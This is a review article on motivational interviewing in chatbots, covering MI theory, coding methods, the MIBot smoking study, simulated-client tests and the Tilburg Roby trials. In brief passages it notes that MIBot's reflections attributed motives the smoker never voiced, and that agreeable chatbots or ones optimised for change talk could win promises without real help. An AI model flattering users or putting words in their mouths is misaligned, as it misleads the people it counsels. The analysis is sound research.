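# Motivational interviewing and active listening in conversational AI: effects, manipulation, dependence and the design of an assistant's character

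## What motivational interviewing and active listening are

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counseling style that helps a person resolve mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less, by drawing out their own reasons for it. Active listening is an older and broader skill in which the listener shows understanding without judgment, mainly by restating what the speaker means and feels. Counselors, nurses and probation officers learn both. Developers now build them into chatbots, either by writing every reply in advance or by instructing a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that composes its own replies. A chatbot that talks like a counselor might help people change, but it might also steer them toward something they did not choose, or they might come to depend on it too much.

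### Rogers and reflective listening

Both practices descend from the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who in the late 1950s set out the conditions under which, he thought, people change in therapy. The counselor needs empathy, meaning an accurate understanding of what the client thinks and feels; unconditional positive regard, an acceptance the client does not have to earn; and congruence (or genuineness), which means being a real person with the client rather than putting on a professional manner. Rogers held that these conditions were necessary and sufficient for change, which would make advice, diagnosis and technique unnecessary.

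A counselor's attitudes help a client only if the client can perceive them. Counselors usually show empathy through reflections, which are statements that give back what the client said or seems to mean. If a client says, "I was awake until three again," a simple reflection restates the content, as in "You hardly slept." A complex reflection guesses at what the client hasn't said, as in "You've started to dread the nights." If the guess is wrong, the client can correct it, and the counselor still learns something.

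Miller (2023) recalls in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* that Rogers came to worry that people would mistake the technique for the empathy. This worry is unavoidable with a chatbot, because software can produce a fluent reflection whether or not there is any empathy behind it. Researchers therefore usually measure perceived empathy, which is how understood people say they feel.

### From a drinking trial to a method

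MI grew out of an unexpected finding by William Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, in a trial comparing behavior therapies for problem drinking. He had trained nine counselors in the therapies and in empathic listening, and three supervisors ranked the counselors by the empathy they showed. The therapies were about equally effective, but clients' results differed from counselor to counselor. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) reports a correlation of .82 between counselors' empathy and their clients' drinking six months later. Empathy accounted for two thirds of the variance in drinking at that point, half after a year and a quarter after two years. With only nine counselors in the sample, it would be unwise to expect such a large correlation again, but the finding turned Miller's attention to how counselors talk.

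In 1982 Miller spent a sabbatical at a clinic in Norway, where the staff role-played their difficult clients and kept interrupting him to ask why he had reflected one remark and ignored another. He turned his answers into a set of rules, which became a 1983 paper on problem drinkers. He published it at an editor's insistence, though he protested that he had no data. Its main idea was that the client, not the counselor, should voice the arguments for change. Addiction counseling at the time was confrontational. Miller thought this backfired because most problem drinkers are ambivalent about changing, so a counselor who argues for one side prompts them to defend the other.

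Stephen Rollnick, who had been teaching the method in Britain, met Miller in Sydney in 1989, and they published their first book in 1991. Their early workshops concentrated on technique, and trainees seemed to be trying to trick clients into changing. "The words were there, but the music was wrong," Miller writes. In 1995 Miller and Rollnick described what they had left out, which they called the spirit of MI.

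Miller and Rollnick (2023) set out the current version, which has four parts, in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*. Partnership treats clients as the experts on their own lives. Acceptance means respect without judgment, but Miller and Rollnick stress that it "does not mean agreement or approval". Software built to be agreeable can easily blur that distinction. Empowerment means calling on strengths the person already has and supporting their right to choose. Compassion is a commitment to put the client's well-being first. Miller and Rollnick added it in 2013 because practitioners can use the same skills to serve themselves. Apps designed to keep people talking carry a similar risk.

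A conversation in this style has four processes:

- **Engaging:** building a relationship in which the client feels heard.
- **Focusing:** agreeing on what the conversation is about.
- **Evoking:** drawing out the client's own motives for change.
- **Planning:** working out how to do it.

They overlap, and a counselor often has to return to an earlier one. Counselors use the same core skills in all of them: open questions (ones that can't be answered with yes or no), affirmations, reflections and summaries. Counselors affirm by recognizing a client's real strength or effort, not by endorsing the client's opinion. They may also give information and advice, preferably after asking whether the client wants it.

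### Where MI departs from plain listening

A listener in Rogers's style follows the speaker, whereas an MI counselor guides the conversation in a particular direction. Miller and Rollnick place MI between following and directing, and compare the counselor to a travel guide, who neither chooses the destination nor just follows the traveler.

An MI counselor steers the conversation by choosing which parts of what the client says to reflect. A client might say, "I love a glass of wine in the evening, but I'm wrecked the next day." Reflecting either half would be accurate. The counselor acknowledges the wine, then reflects the bad mornings and asks to hear more about them. The remark about the next day is change talk, which is anything the client says in favor of changing, and the remark about loving wine is sustain talk, which is anything they say in favor of staying as they are.

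Counselors divide change talk into preparatory statements and statements that are closer to action. Preparatory statements express desire ("I want to"), ability ("I could"), reasons ("if I stopped, I'd sleep") or need ("I have to"). Statements closer to action express commitment ("I will") or activation ("I'm willing to try"), or report steps already taken ("I poured the rest away"). Each kind has an opposite in sustain talk.

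This selectivity matters because staying neutral does not keep a counselor from influencing the client. A popular counseling exercise has clients give equal attention to the pros and cons of a change. According to Miller, trials show that this tends to lower ambivalent people's commitment to change.

What a therapist says can influence the patient's very next statement. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* covers 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia. When the therapist asked about not taking medication, the patient's next statement was sustain talk 58 percent of the time and change talk 8 percent. After a two-sided question, it was change talk 36 percent of the time and sustain talk 19 percent. Affirmations and reminders that the choice was the patient's were followed by a neutral statement nine times in ten, although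 the researchers had expected more change talk.

### Coding a conversation

Miller and Rose report that clinicians' ratings of their own MI skill are unrelated to what trained coders hear on tape. Measuring fidelity, or how closely a counselor follows the method, therefore requires coding each utterance. Miller's *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (2000) covers both counselor and client, and has coders go through a recording at least three times. A shorter system from Miller's research center in New Mexico, CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, needs only one pass through 20 minutes of a session but omits the client's change talk.

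The invented conversation below concerns wine on weeknights. Each row holds one remark by the counselor and the client's answer, with their codes.

| Counselor | Code | Client | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How does the wine fit into your week?" | Open question | "It's how I switch off. I'd hate to lose that." | Sustain talk (reason); sustain talk (desire) |
| "It tells you the working day is over." | Complex reflection | "And then I'm useless until ten the next morning." | Change talk (reason) |
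| "You can't get going until mid-morning." | Simple reflection | "My daughter has started to notice. I want to be awake at breakfast." | Change talk (reason); change talk (desire) |
| "You should keep it to weekends." | Advice without permission | "I couldn't, not with this job." | Sustain talk (ability) |
| "Whatever I think, it's your decision." | Emphasizing the client's control | "I can go without it, mind you. I did all of January." | Change talk (ability) |
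| "A whole month took determination." | Affirmation | "I suppose it did." | Neutral |
| "Breakfast with her is worth more to you than the second glass." | Complex reflection | "I need to sort this out." | Change talk (need) |
| "What would a first step be?" | Open question | "I'll leave it out on Mondays and Tuesdays." | Change talk (commitment) |

The unrequested advice is the only remark that breaks with the method, and it gets the reply that MI theory predicts. The three standard measures follow from simple counts:

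| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of MI-consistent utterances | MI-consistent ÷ (MI-consistent + MI-inconsistent) | 7 ÷ 8 = 88% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | All reflections ÷ all questions | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| Share of change talk | Change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk) | 6 ÷ 9 = 67% |

Lyssn, a company that sells automated coding of counseling sessions, lists a reflection-to-question ratio of 1 as fair and 2 as good, so this counselor falls in between. Lyssn also expects at least 40 percent of reflections to be complex, and 50 percent for a good rating. Two of this counselor's three reflections are complex, which meets both thresholds. If the counselor had answered the remark about breakfast with a reflection instead of advice, the ratio would have reached 2 and the share of MI-consistent utterances would have reached 100 percent.

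These numbers don't measure whether the counselor's reflections steer the client toward change. If the counselor had spent all three reflections on how pleasant the wine is, the ratio and the MI-consistent share would be the same, even though the conversation would have been moving away from change. The MITI addresses this with overall ratings of how well the counselor cultivates change talk and softens sustain talk. A chatbot's developer who reports only counts has shown that the program sounds like MI, but a reader still needs the client's side of the transcript to know whether the client was moving toward change.

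### Two explanations, unequally supported

Miller and Rose distinguish two explanations of why MI works, which could both be true. The relational hypothesis is that the counselor's empathy and the spirit of the method promote change by themselves, much as Rogers thought. The technical hypothesis is that skillful MI raises change talk and lowers sustain talk, and that this shift in what clients say predicts what they do afterwards.

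*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) was an early test of the chain from counselor style to client talk to behavior. The study offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up, in which the same counselors used a confrontational style with some clients and a reflective style with others. Clients in the reflective condition voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance, as sustain talk was then known, which supports the link from counselor to client. The link from talk to behavior held only in part. Clients who had resisted more were drinking more up to two years later, but the amount of change talk did not predict drinking.

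Paul Amrhein, a psycholinguist, studied tapes of drug users in a later trial and rated how strong each statement was instead of counting statements. He found that only the strength of commitment language directly predicted abstinence, and that a rise in strength during the session mattered most. The trial had shown no overall benefit from MI, and his analysis suggested a reason. Among clients who did badly, commitment fell sharply at two points, roughly when the therapist presented test results and again when the therapist asked for a plan. Miller's manual required the therapist to complete both steps in a single session, whether or not the client was ready.

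Evidence from many studies now supports the technical hypothesis more than the relational one. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. MI-consistent skills were associated with more change talk (r = .55) but also more sustain talk (r = .40), presumably because good listening gets people to talk about both sides. Using shares instead of raw counts, the meta-analysis supported each step of the technical hypothesis. A higher share of MI-consistent utterances was associated with a higher share of change talk (r = .11), which was associated with less risky behavior at follow-up (r = −.16). These correlations are weak, accounting for about 1 and 3 percent of the variance. Sustain talk alone predicted worse outcomes (r = .19), while change talk alone again did not reliably predict outcomes.

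Neither empathy nor MI spirit predicted outcomes in the same analysis. This seems inconsistent with general psychotherapy research, where Miller finds that accurate empathy has the strongest effect of any therapist skill. One possible reason is that counselors in clinical trials have all been trained in empathy and differ too little in it for a correlation to appear. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the relational hypothesis in ordinary practice.

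Few experiments have tested the components of MI separately. In one randomized trial that Miller describes, client-centered counseling without the technical part did no better than a control condition, and adding the technical part improved outcomes. Morgenstern and colleagues later found that full MI brought change sooner than the relational elements alone, but the groups were doing equally well by the end of treatment. Outcomes were also comparable in a follow-up trial. Eliciting change talk therefore probably helps, perhaps mostly by speeding up change.

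Change talk might also have no effect of its own and only accompany a decision that the client is making in private. Miller and Rose take this possibility seriously, remarking that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would be unlikely to make it so. Clients can also profess commitments they don't intend to keep. A chatbot trained to maximize change talk might therefore get very good at eliciting promises without helping people change.

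### What human counselors achieve

By 2022 researchers had described more than 1,900 controlled trials involving MI. Miller, who invented the method, estimates that between two thirds and three quarters of trials report significant benefits, with small to medium effects on average. He acknowledges that results vary widely between studies, between sites in the same study, and between counselors at the same site.

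The best-known trial, Project MATCH, assigned 1,726 people with alcohol problems to one of three treatments. Four sessions of MI combined with feedback on the client's test results did as well as twelve sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy or of a therapy based on the 12-step program. Much of MI's appeal to health services comes from findings like this, because MI is shorter than the alternatives even if it may not work better. MI also seems to work better when added to another treatment than when used alone. In three early trials, a single MI session at the start of a substance-use program doubled the rate of total abstinence three to six months later.

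MI can slow down people who have already decided to change if the counselor keeps asking about their reasons when they need a plan.

MI can change behavior without improving health. In *Motivational interviewing increases physical activity for adults with low back pain*, Barrett, Dunford and colleagues (2026) combined eight randomized trials. MI raised physical activity by a moderate 0.57 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 1.03), but pain and disability did not improve. They rated the certainty of the activity evidence as low. Only one of the eight trials had assessed fidelity thoroughly, so it is hard to know how much MI patients in the others received.

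MI has had less success with smoking than with drinking. Miller and Rose list smoking trials among those in which MI had no effect. Miller says that the earliest trials "showed little promise" but that later ones were positive enough to make MI an evidence-based component of treatment, citing two reviews from 2010. Evidence for MI as one component of treatment gives little reason to expect that a conversation about quitting, whether with a person or an AI, will by itself make many people quit.

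Differences in how well clinicians deliver MI presumably explain some of the variation. After a workshop, clinicians believe they have learned MI but barely change what they do with clients. Feedback on recorded sessions and individual coaching produce lasting skill, but they are expensive. This is one of the better arguments for trying software, which does not revert to old behavior after training.

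### From ELIZA to language models

Reflection was among the first things computers did in conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose most famous script imitated a Rogerian therapist. It searched the typed sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and put the rest into a template, so "my mother" came back as "your mother". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on." Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapist because the role allows a speaker to know almost nothing about the world. ELIZA produced simple reflections of a sort, but it had no goal for the conversation and so could not favor change talk over sustain talk.

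Developers now have four main ways to put MI into software, and they often combine them.

A scripted chatbot chooses from replies that people wrote in advance. A clinician can check every line before a client reads it, but the reflections tend to be generic because their author could not know what the client would type.

Prompting an LLM means giving it written instructions to behave as an MI counselor. The model can then reflect what each person says or implies. But the developer no longer controls the exact wording and has to rely on the instructions to keep the conversation going in the intended direction.

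In a staged workflow, a surrounding program decides which part of the conversation comes next. Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, describe such a chatbot for smokers. They used more than 450 session transcripts to build decision trees and a vocabulary of change talk, so that the program could detect whether a smoker was leaning toward quitting and choose its reply to match. Because it responded only to the latest message, it easily strayed from the subject of smoking, so they added templates for 12 themed sessions to keep it on topic. Users liked the anonymity and the reminders but complained of misunderstandings and poor rapport. A workflow that moves on to the quit plan regardless of the user's answers would repeat the mistake in Miller's manual.

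Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behavior, such as transcripts of skilled counselors. The style then becomes part of the model and depends less on instructions. But the result can be no better than the transcripts, and good, reliably coded MI sessions are scarce.

Research on the results of AI-delivered MI is still at an early stage. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies of AI systems delivering MI, published between 2018 and early 2025. Nine of the systems followed rules and four used LLMs. Smoking was the most common target, in six studies. Thirteen studies reported that the system was feasible or that users accepted it. Three studies were randomized trials, and three reported substantial changes in behavior. Only six assessed fidelity to MI, though developers of LLM counselors such as MIBot, a chatbot for smokers,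 have since measured it more closely.

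## MIBot: a chatbot that counsels smokers

MIBot is a chatbot meant to move smokers toward a decision to quit. Engineers at the University of Toronto build it with clinicians from the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health. The earliest version, from 2018, chose its replies from a script. By 2022 MIBot still asked scripted questions, but a language model wrote a reflection after each answer. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) dropped the script and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write every reply. They tested this version on 106 smokers and published the transcripts, so the study is one of the better sources for judging how meaningful a high score for fidelity to motivational interviewing is.

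### One long prompt

The team's first prompt had three lines. It cast GPT-4o as a skilled MI counselor, gave it the job of helping smokers resolve their ambivalence, and told it to greet the client by name. The team tried each draft on two kinds of stand-in smoker. Some were researchers playing a part. The others were separate copies of GPT-4o with an invented life story, such as a man who works 60 hours a week, has just missed a promotion and has a wife who keeps telling him to quit. Engineers and clinicians then read the transcripts together and rewrote the prompt, until they were informally satisfied. They list five changes as the most important:

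| Weakness | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Long replies that could overwhelm a client | Keep replies short and never talk more than the client |
| Language that some clients might not follow | Use simple words and adapt to the client |
| Early guesses about how much the client smokes | Assume no knowledge of the client's nicotine use |
| Too little rapport before the subject of smoking | Begin with friendly general conversation and move to smoking gradually |
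| Planning before the client is ready | Wait for more change talk and less sustain talk, then summarize and ask permission to plan |

The last change guards against the premature planning that Miller's manual had required. If the client becomes defensive or hesitant, MIBot is supposed to go back to exploring reasons.

GPT-4o did not always follow these instructions. The team had banned openings such as "It sounds like" and "It seems like", but the chatbot used them four times in the one conversation that Ali and colleagues print in full. The smoker in that conversation typed a few words at a time and usually got about three sentences back.

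Some of the reflections also went beyond what the smoker had said. When asked what the money saved on cigarettes might pay for, the smoker answered "home decor", but had no changes in mind when MIBot asked which ones they had been dreaming of. The closing summary still mentioned "excitement about transforming your living space". Human counselors guess wrong too, and a talkative client will correct them, but this smoker didn't correct MIBot. A coder would probably count the remark as a reflection, although it credits the smoker with a motive for quitting that they never expressed.

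### Three programs that monitor the conversation

Three more copies of GPT-4o, each with its own prompt, run alongside the counselor.

The moderator checks the counselor's latest message, using up to five recent exchanges as context. It flags anything that encourages self-harm or directly encourages the client to keep smoking, and GPT-4o then writes a replacement, with a limit of five attempts. In the study, it never needed more than four. Ali and colleagues describe the moderator as highly sensitive, with many false alarms, although it is prompted to flag only clear cases.

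A second program flags clients who deliberately steer the conversation away from smoking. It does not flag doubtful cases, because its main purpose was to remove unserious participants from the data. A third program detects when the counselor or the client is trying to end the conversation. The counselor then sums up and asks whether the client would like to continue, so the client decides whether the conversation ends.

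None of the three programs is meant to detect a client in crisis, since the moderator judges only what the counselor writes. They also don't check whether the counselor is gradually departing from MI. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025), a thesis from the same project, describes a fourth program that limited session length because the researchers were paying for participants' time, which cut some conversations short.

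### What 106 smokers reported

In November 2024 the team recruited people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Out of 159 they kept 106. These were smokers who rated their confidence of succeeding at 5 or lower out of 10, or who were confident but saw little importance in quitting. The typical conversation lasted 19 minutes. Participants rated themselves three times:

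| Rating (0 to 10) | Before | Just after | One week later | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | Significant (p < .001) |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | Significant (p < .005) |
| Readiness to start now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | Not significant (p = .22) |

Ali and colleagues made confidence in being able to quit their main measure because earlier research had found that it predicts quitting best. About 60 percent of participants gained confidence and about one in seven lost some, but participants don't seem to have become any readier to start quitting. They also reported whether they had tried to quit during the week, but the paper doesn't give those results.

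Smokers rated MIBot's empathy highly, giving it 42 out of 50 on CARE, a ten-question survey that patients use to rate clinicians. Nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, and 48 percent of their ratings were perfect scores, compared with 11 percent of MIBot's. MIBot scored lowest on making a plan of action with the client, possibly because the team had worked hard to stop it from planning too soon.

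Whether MIBot scores higher than human practitioners depends on which practitioners it is compared with. In the thesis, Ali replaced the nurses' score with an average of 40 from a meta-analysis of 64 studies of health practitioners, which puts MIBot ahead. Users' expectations may also affect the score. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (2025) compares two groups of smokers who talked to the same older version of MIBot, one just before ChatGPT came out and the other six months later. The later group found it significantly less empathic. MIBot's 2024 score of 42 might therefore be lower if it were measured today, when people are used to much better chatbots.

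### How much of the gain MIBot caused

The study had no control group, so the gain of 1.7 points includes any change that would have happened without the chatbot. Regression to the mean probably contributed, since people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time.

Suppose a smoker's confidence is 4, 5, 6 or 7 depending on the day, each equally often. A study that admits only people who score 5 or below will admit this smoker on a day of 4 or 5, with an average score of 4.5. A week later, the expected score is the smoker's usual average, 5.5. The smoker seems to have gained a point, even without counseling. The study never admits the smoker on a day of 6 or 7, after which the score would tend to fall.

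The size of the effect depends on how stable the ratings are. If *r* is the correlation between ratings a week apart, a group selected for low scores should drift back toward the average by about (1 − *r*) times its distance from it. An earlier, unselected sample of 143 smokers in the same project had an average confidence of 4.5. If the 2024 recruits were similar, the selected group began 1.7 points below average:

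| Correlation between the two ratings | Expected gain without any counseling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.3 points |
| 0.6 | 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.7 points |
| 0 | 1.0 × 1.7 = 1.7 points |

Regression to the mean could easily explain a fifth to two fifths of the gain. It could explain all of it only if a smoker's confidence one week were unrelated to their confidence the week before, which is hard to believe.

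Brown and Kumar's *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections for Increasing Readiness to Quit* reports that, in the 2022 data, 100 smokers selected in the same way gained an average of 1.3 points with the last of the partly scripted versions. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* adds the 43 smokers excluded by that selection, and the average gain for all 143 was 0.86. The confident smokers' average score must therefore have fallen slightly, as expected from regression to the mean. If the conversation helped everyone equally, selection added about 0.4 points to the published figure. This is only an estimate, because people who start at 7 or 8 have less room to rise and may need MI less. A repeat with 129 new smokers, also unselected, found an average gain of 0.60.

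Regression to the mean doesn't explain the timing very well. In the 2024 study the entire gain had appeared by the end of the conversation, too soon for day-to-day variation to have much effect. But participants are also most likely to give the answer they think the researchers want at that point. They received £5.50 for the session and £1 for the follow-up, and Prolific had admitted them partly on their record of approved work. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered with payment in mind. The gain did last a week, which is weak evidence that participants weren't just being polite, although the same researchers were paying for the second survey.

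The closest thing to a control group is an older version of MIBot that did not use reflections. It asked five scripted questions and thanked the smoker for each answer. Confidence still rose by 1.0 points over the following week, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for the three versions with reflections. Brown and Kumar tested the four versions on separate groups recruited at different times, so the differences are uncertain. If the differences are real, reflections added 0.2 or 0.3 points. The other point could come from selection, from the wish to please or from the questions, which were not neutral because smokers had to say what they disliked about smoking and what they would change. Quit attempts did not change significantly with any version.

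I would therefore treat 1.7 as an upper limit on what a conversation with MIBot does for confidence.

### Who coded the transcripts

Ali and colleagues found that 98 percent of MIBot's utterances were consistent with MI. In public recordings of human counseling demonstrations, the figure was 92 percent for good sessions and 48 percent for poor ones. They did the coding with AutoMISC, a program that splits each message into utterances and uses GPT-4o to categorize each one.

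GPT-4o thus wrote the replies, screened them and graded them. A model may approve of its own habits, so the team had four people, two of them MI experts, code ten of the transcripts by hand. Agreement across all the coders, human and automatic, was substantial (a kappa of .68 for the counselor's remarks and .67 for the client's, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The codes are therefore far from arbitrary. But they are less solid than a figure like 98 percent suggests, as became clear when Ali recoded the same conversations with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and a revised version of the program:

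| Sessions | MI-consistent share, first coding → recoding | Reflections per question | Share of change talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIBot | 98% → 99% | 1.3 → 0.9 | 59% → 68% |
| Good human sessions | 92% → 88% | 2.3 → 2.3 | 53% → 68% |
| Poor human sessions | 48% → 44% | 0.7 → 1.0 | 23% → 37% |

The MI-consistent share hardly changed, but MIBot's reflection-to-question ratio fell from within the recommended range to slightly below that of the poor human sessions. It also no longer led good counselors in change talk.

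The scoring rules also favor a chatbot. Ali and colleagues counted every question as MI-consistent, whereas the standard formula counts only open ones, so a counselor who asked only yes-or-no questions would score 100 percent. They expect this made little difference, because MIBot seldom asked closed questions. A more general problem is that counselors also earn credit for "support", which includes agreeing or siding with the client, and lose points mainly for warnings, orders, confrontation and unrequested advice. An agreeable chatbot could therefore score very well without understanding the client. LLMs rarely scold anyone, and MIBot's prompt forbids unrequested advice, so MIBot has few ways to lose points.

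### Fidelity in other chatbots

Other teams have reached similar results with human coders, though on a small scale. Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, built a chatbot called Aimi on Meta's Llama 3.3. Where MIBot relies on one long prompt, Aimi works out which of the four MI processes the conversation has reached, plans a reply that suits it, and only then writes the reply. Eighteen adults each discussed exercise by text with Aimi, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. One MI expert coded the sessions, with these median results:

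| Measure | Aimi | Novice human coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |

The human coach had taken only a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher, so this is a modest standard to beat. The participants were also all playing someone inactive, although two thirds already met the guidelines for exercise. That may be why Aimi drew out 91 percent change talk, while MIBot, with real smokers, drew out 59 or 68 percent. Participants' ratings of the three coaches, including for empathy, did not differ significantly, but a study of 18 people could detect only large differences. Some participants found Aimi long-winded and thought it used too many reflections.

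A Stanford team instead asked clients to judge how closely the chatbot followed MI. Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* summarizes the study, in which 45 young adults who had at least ten drinks a week talked to a GPT-4 chatbot about alcohol. The researchers refined the chatbot after the first eight sessions, and ratings of its relationship skills rose from 67 to 83 out of 100. Clients can report how the counseling felt, but most have no training in MI and cannot tell whether it followed the method. The study had no comparison group or follow-up, so it could not show whether the chatbot changed how much participants drank.

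Fine-tuning seems to teach models the style of MI more easily than complex reflection, its hardest skill. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 Chinese counseling conversations in the style of MI and trained three small models on the rewritten versions. Two human raters gave the models overall scores close to those of real MI sessions, but the models produced fewer complex reflections.

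Simulated clients are cheaper than real ones, but they can be far too easy to persuade. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the MIBot transcripts into 83 client profiles and had an LLM play each one. They tested MIBot, a new chatbot called MI-Evoke, and a third chatbot that was deliberately confrontational. Each chatbot tried to get the client to commit to a next step. With ordinary simulated clients, MIBot succeeded in 94 percent of conversations and the confrontational chatbot in 89 percent.

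Zhu and colleagues then made the clients stricter. The new clients revealed a motive only when the counselor asked for it properly, and they ended the conversation if the counselor kept pressing for a plan too early. The confrontational chatbot now never succeeded, while MIBot succeeded 23 percent of the time and MI-Evoke 99 percent. MI-Evoke had an unfair advantage because it received the same signals about the client's state that controlled the simulation, but this does not explain MIBot's drop. MIBot still scored better than MI-Evoke on empathy and on the reflection counts, so those measures did not capture whatever was holding it back. Even the confrontational chatbot's reflections were mostly complex (65 to 68 percent), enough for a good rating by Lyssn's standard.

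These clients followed rules that the researchers wrote from MI theory, so the experiment measures how well each chatbot fits the theory. Real smokers may be more forgiving, or may object to different things.

### Whether higher fidelity helps the smoker

The Toronto team also tested a second MIBot with tighter control over technique. One copy of GPT-4o chose the next move from 14 options, such as an open question, an affirmation or a complex reflection, and another copy wrote it. Ali reports that this version made nearly twice as many reflections per question as the first (1.7 against 0.9). Yet the 93 smokers who used it gained 1.7 points of confidence, the same as with the first version, and rated its empathy at only 36, no higher than the partly scripted chatbot of 2022. Ali suspects that choosing the technique first made the conversation less fluid. The two versions had different participants,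 but the result suggests that raising a chatbot's ratio of reflections to questions does not necessarily improve it.

Fidelity also did not predict which smokers benefited. The correlation between the MI-consistent share and the change in confidence was .01 for the first version and .05 for the second. Nearly every session scored close to 100 percent, and a measure that varies so little can't predict much. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether MI-consistent counseling matters, but they do mean that the score is no use for telling a good MIBot session from a bad one.

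The smokers' own remarks were slightly more informative. Ali scored each remark from −2 for strong sustain talk to +2 for strong change talk and measured how steeply the scores rose during the session. With the first version, smokers whose scores rose more steeply tended to gain more confidence (r = .28, about 8 percent of the variance). With the second version, the correlation was .20, just short of significance. This resembles Amrhein's finding about rising commitment, although Amrhein was predicting abstinence rather than a self-rating.

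High fidelity is evidence that an LLM can hold a short conversation about smoking or exercise in the style of MI, with few of the lectures and warnings that the method rules out. Many human clinicians don't manage this after a workshop, and it is worth checking before anyone offers such a chatbot to patients. High fidelity is not evidence that the chatbot understood the client, that its reflections helped, or that anyone smoked less. All of these studies tested single sessions, so they cannot show whether people tire of the style or come to rely on the chatbot over weeks of use.

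Ali and colleagues planned a randomized trial of MIBot against a simpler digital program, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026. A trial of a different MI chatbot for smokers is further along. Clinical Trials Finder's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* lists it as recruiting, with a September 2025 start, a target of 440 participants and the University of California, San Francisco, as sponsor. To find out whether the reflections themselves help, a trial would need to give its control group the same questions without the reflections and compare how many people in each group stopped smoking.

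## The Tilburg experiments: the same chatbot with and without the technique

The Toronto team compared MIBot with and without reflections, but it recruited the groups at different times. Researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands have run two stricter tests. In each, they randomly assigned smokers to one of two versions of a chatbot called Roby. The two versions covered much the same content in different styles.

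### What a comparison can isolate

A trial that compares an MI chatbot with no treatment measures the combined effect of everything involved in using the chatbot. Users spend a quarter of an hour thinking about smoking, answer questions about it, learn a few facts and may want to give the researchers a good result. Suppose all this raises motivation to quit by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale and the MI style adds another 0.1. The trial would show a gain of 0.7, and the developer might credit MI with all of it. If the second group instead uses a chatbot that asks the same questions in a plainer style, both groups gain the 0.6 and the difference between them is only 0.1.

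A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all needs the larger number, which comes from trials against usual care, such as the Hong Kong trial discussed in the next section. A developer needs the smaller number to decide how the chatbot should talk, but it is harder to find because earlier trials of automated MI mostly used a self-help booklet or a questionnaire alone as the comparison.

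The answer also depends on the second chatbot's style. If people do better with MI than with confrontation, MI may have helped them or confrontation may have discouraged them. The two Tilburg experiments used different comparison styles, which helps to separate these explanations.

### MI against a neutral style

He, Basar and colleagues (2022), in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, tested Roby on 153 smokers in the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People had written all of Roby's replies in advance. In the first session Roby asked the usual intake questions, such as how soon after waking the person smoked and whether they intended to quit. After a break of about five minutes, meant to resemble a waiting room, it told them how common smoking was in their age group and turned to reasons for quitting. The two versions differed as follows:

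| Point in the conversation | MI-style Roby | Neutral Roby |
|---|---|---|
| The person smokes within five minutes of waking | "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day." | "you smoke within 5 min after waking up" |
| Other answers | A reflection or an affirmation, such as "You're thinking about it, that's already a first step." | "Ok, thanks" or "Got it, let's move on" |
| Reasons to quit | "What, according to you, would be some good things about not smoking?" | A list of common reasons |
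| Figures on smoking in the person's age group | Asks permission first | Gives the figures directly |

The MI style made no detectable difference. On five-point scales, engagement ended at 3.43 with the MI version and 3.37 with the neutral one, therapeutic alliance at 3.35 and 3.30, and perceived empathy at 3.46 and 3.35. Motivation to quit rose from 6.1 to 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, almost equally in both groups.

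However, the neutral version also contained some MI. Repeating "you smoke within 5 min after waking up" to someone who has just said so is a simple reflection, and a coder would probably count it as one. Participants rated how MI-like their chatbot had been, and the neutral version scored 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for the MI version. The difference was statistically significant but small, so the experiment compared two chatbots that participants found fairly MI-like, one slightly more so than the other.

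Participants may also have cared more about whether Roby could follow the conversation. They rated its competence at about 4.1 out of 5, although the transcripts show it sometimes misunderstood them. Those who found it more competent also tended to find it more empathic (r of about .5). Competence might make a chatbot seem empathic, or people who liked Roby might have rated it highly on everything.

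### MI against confrontation

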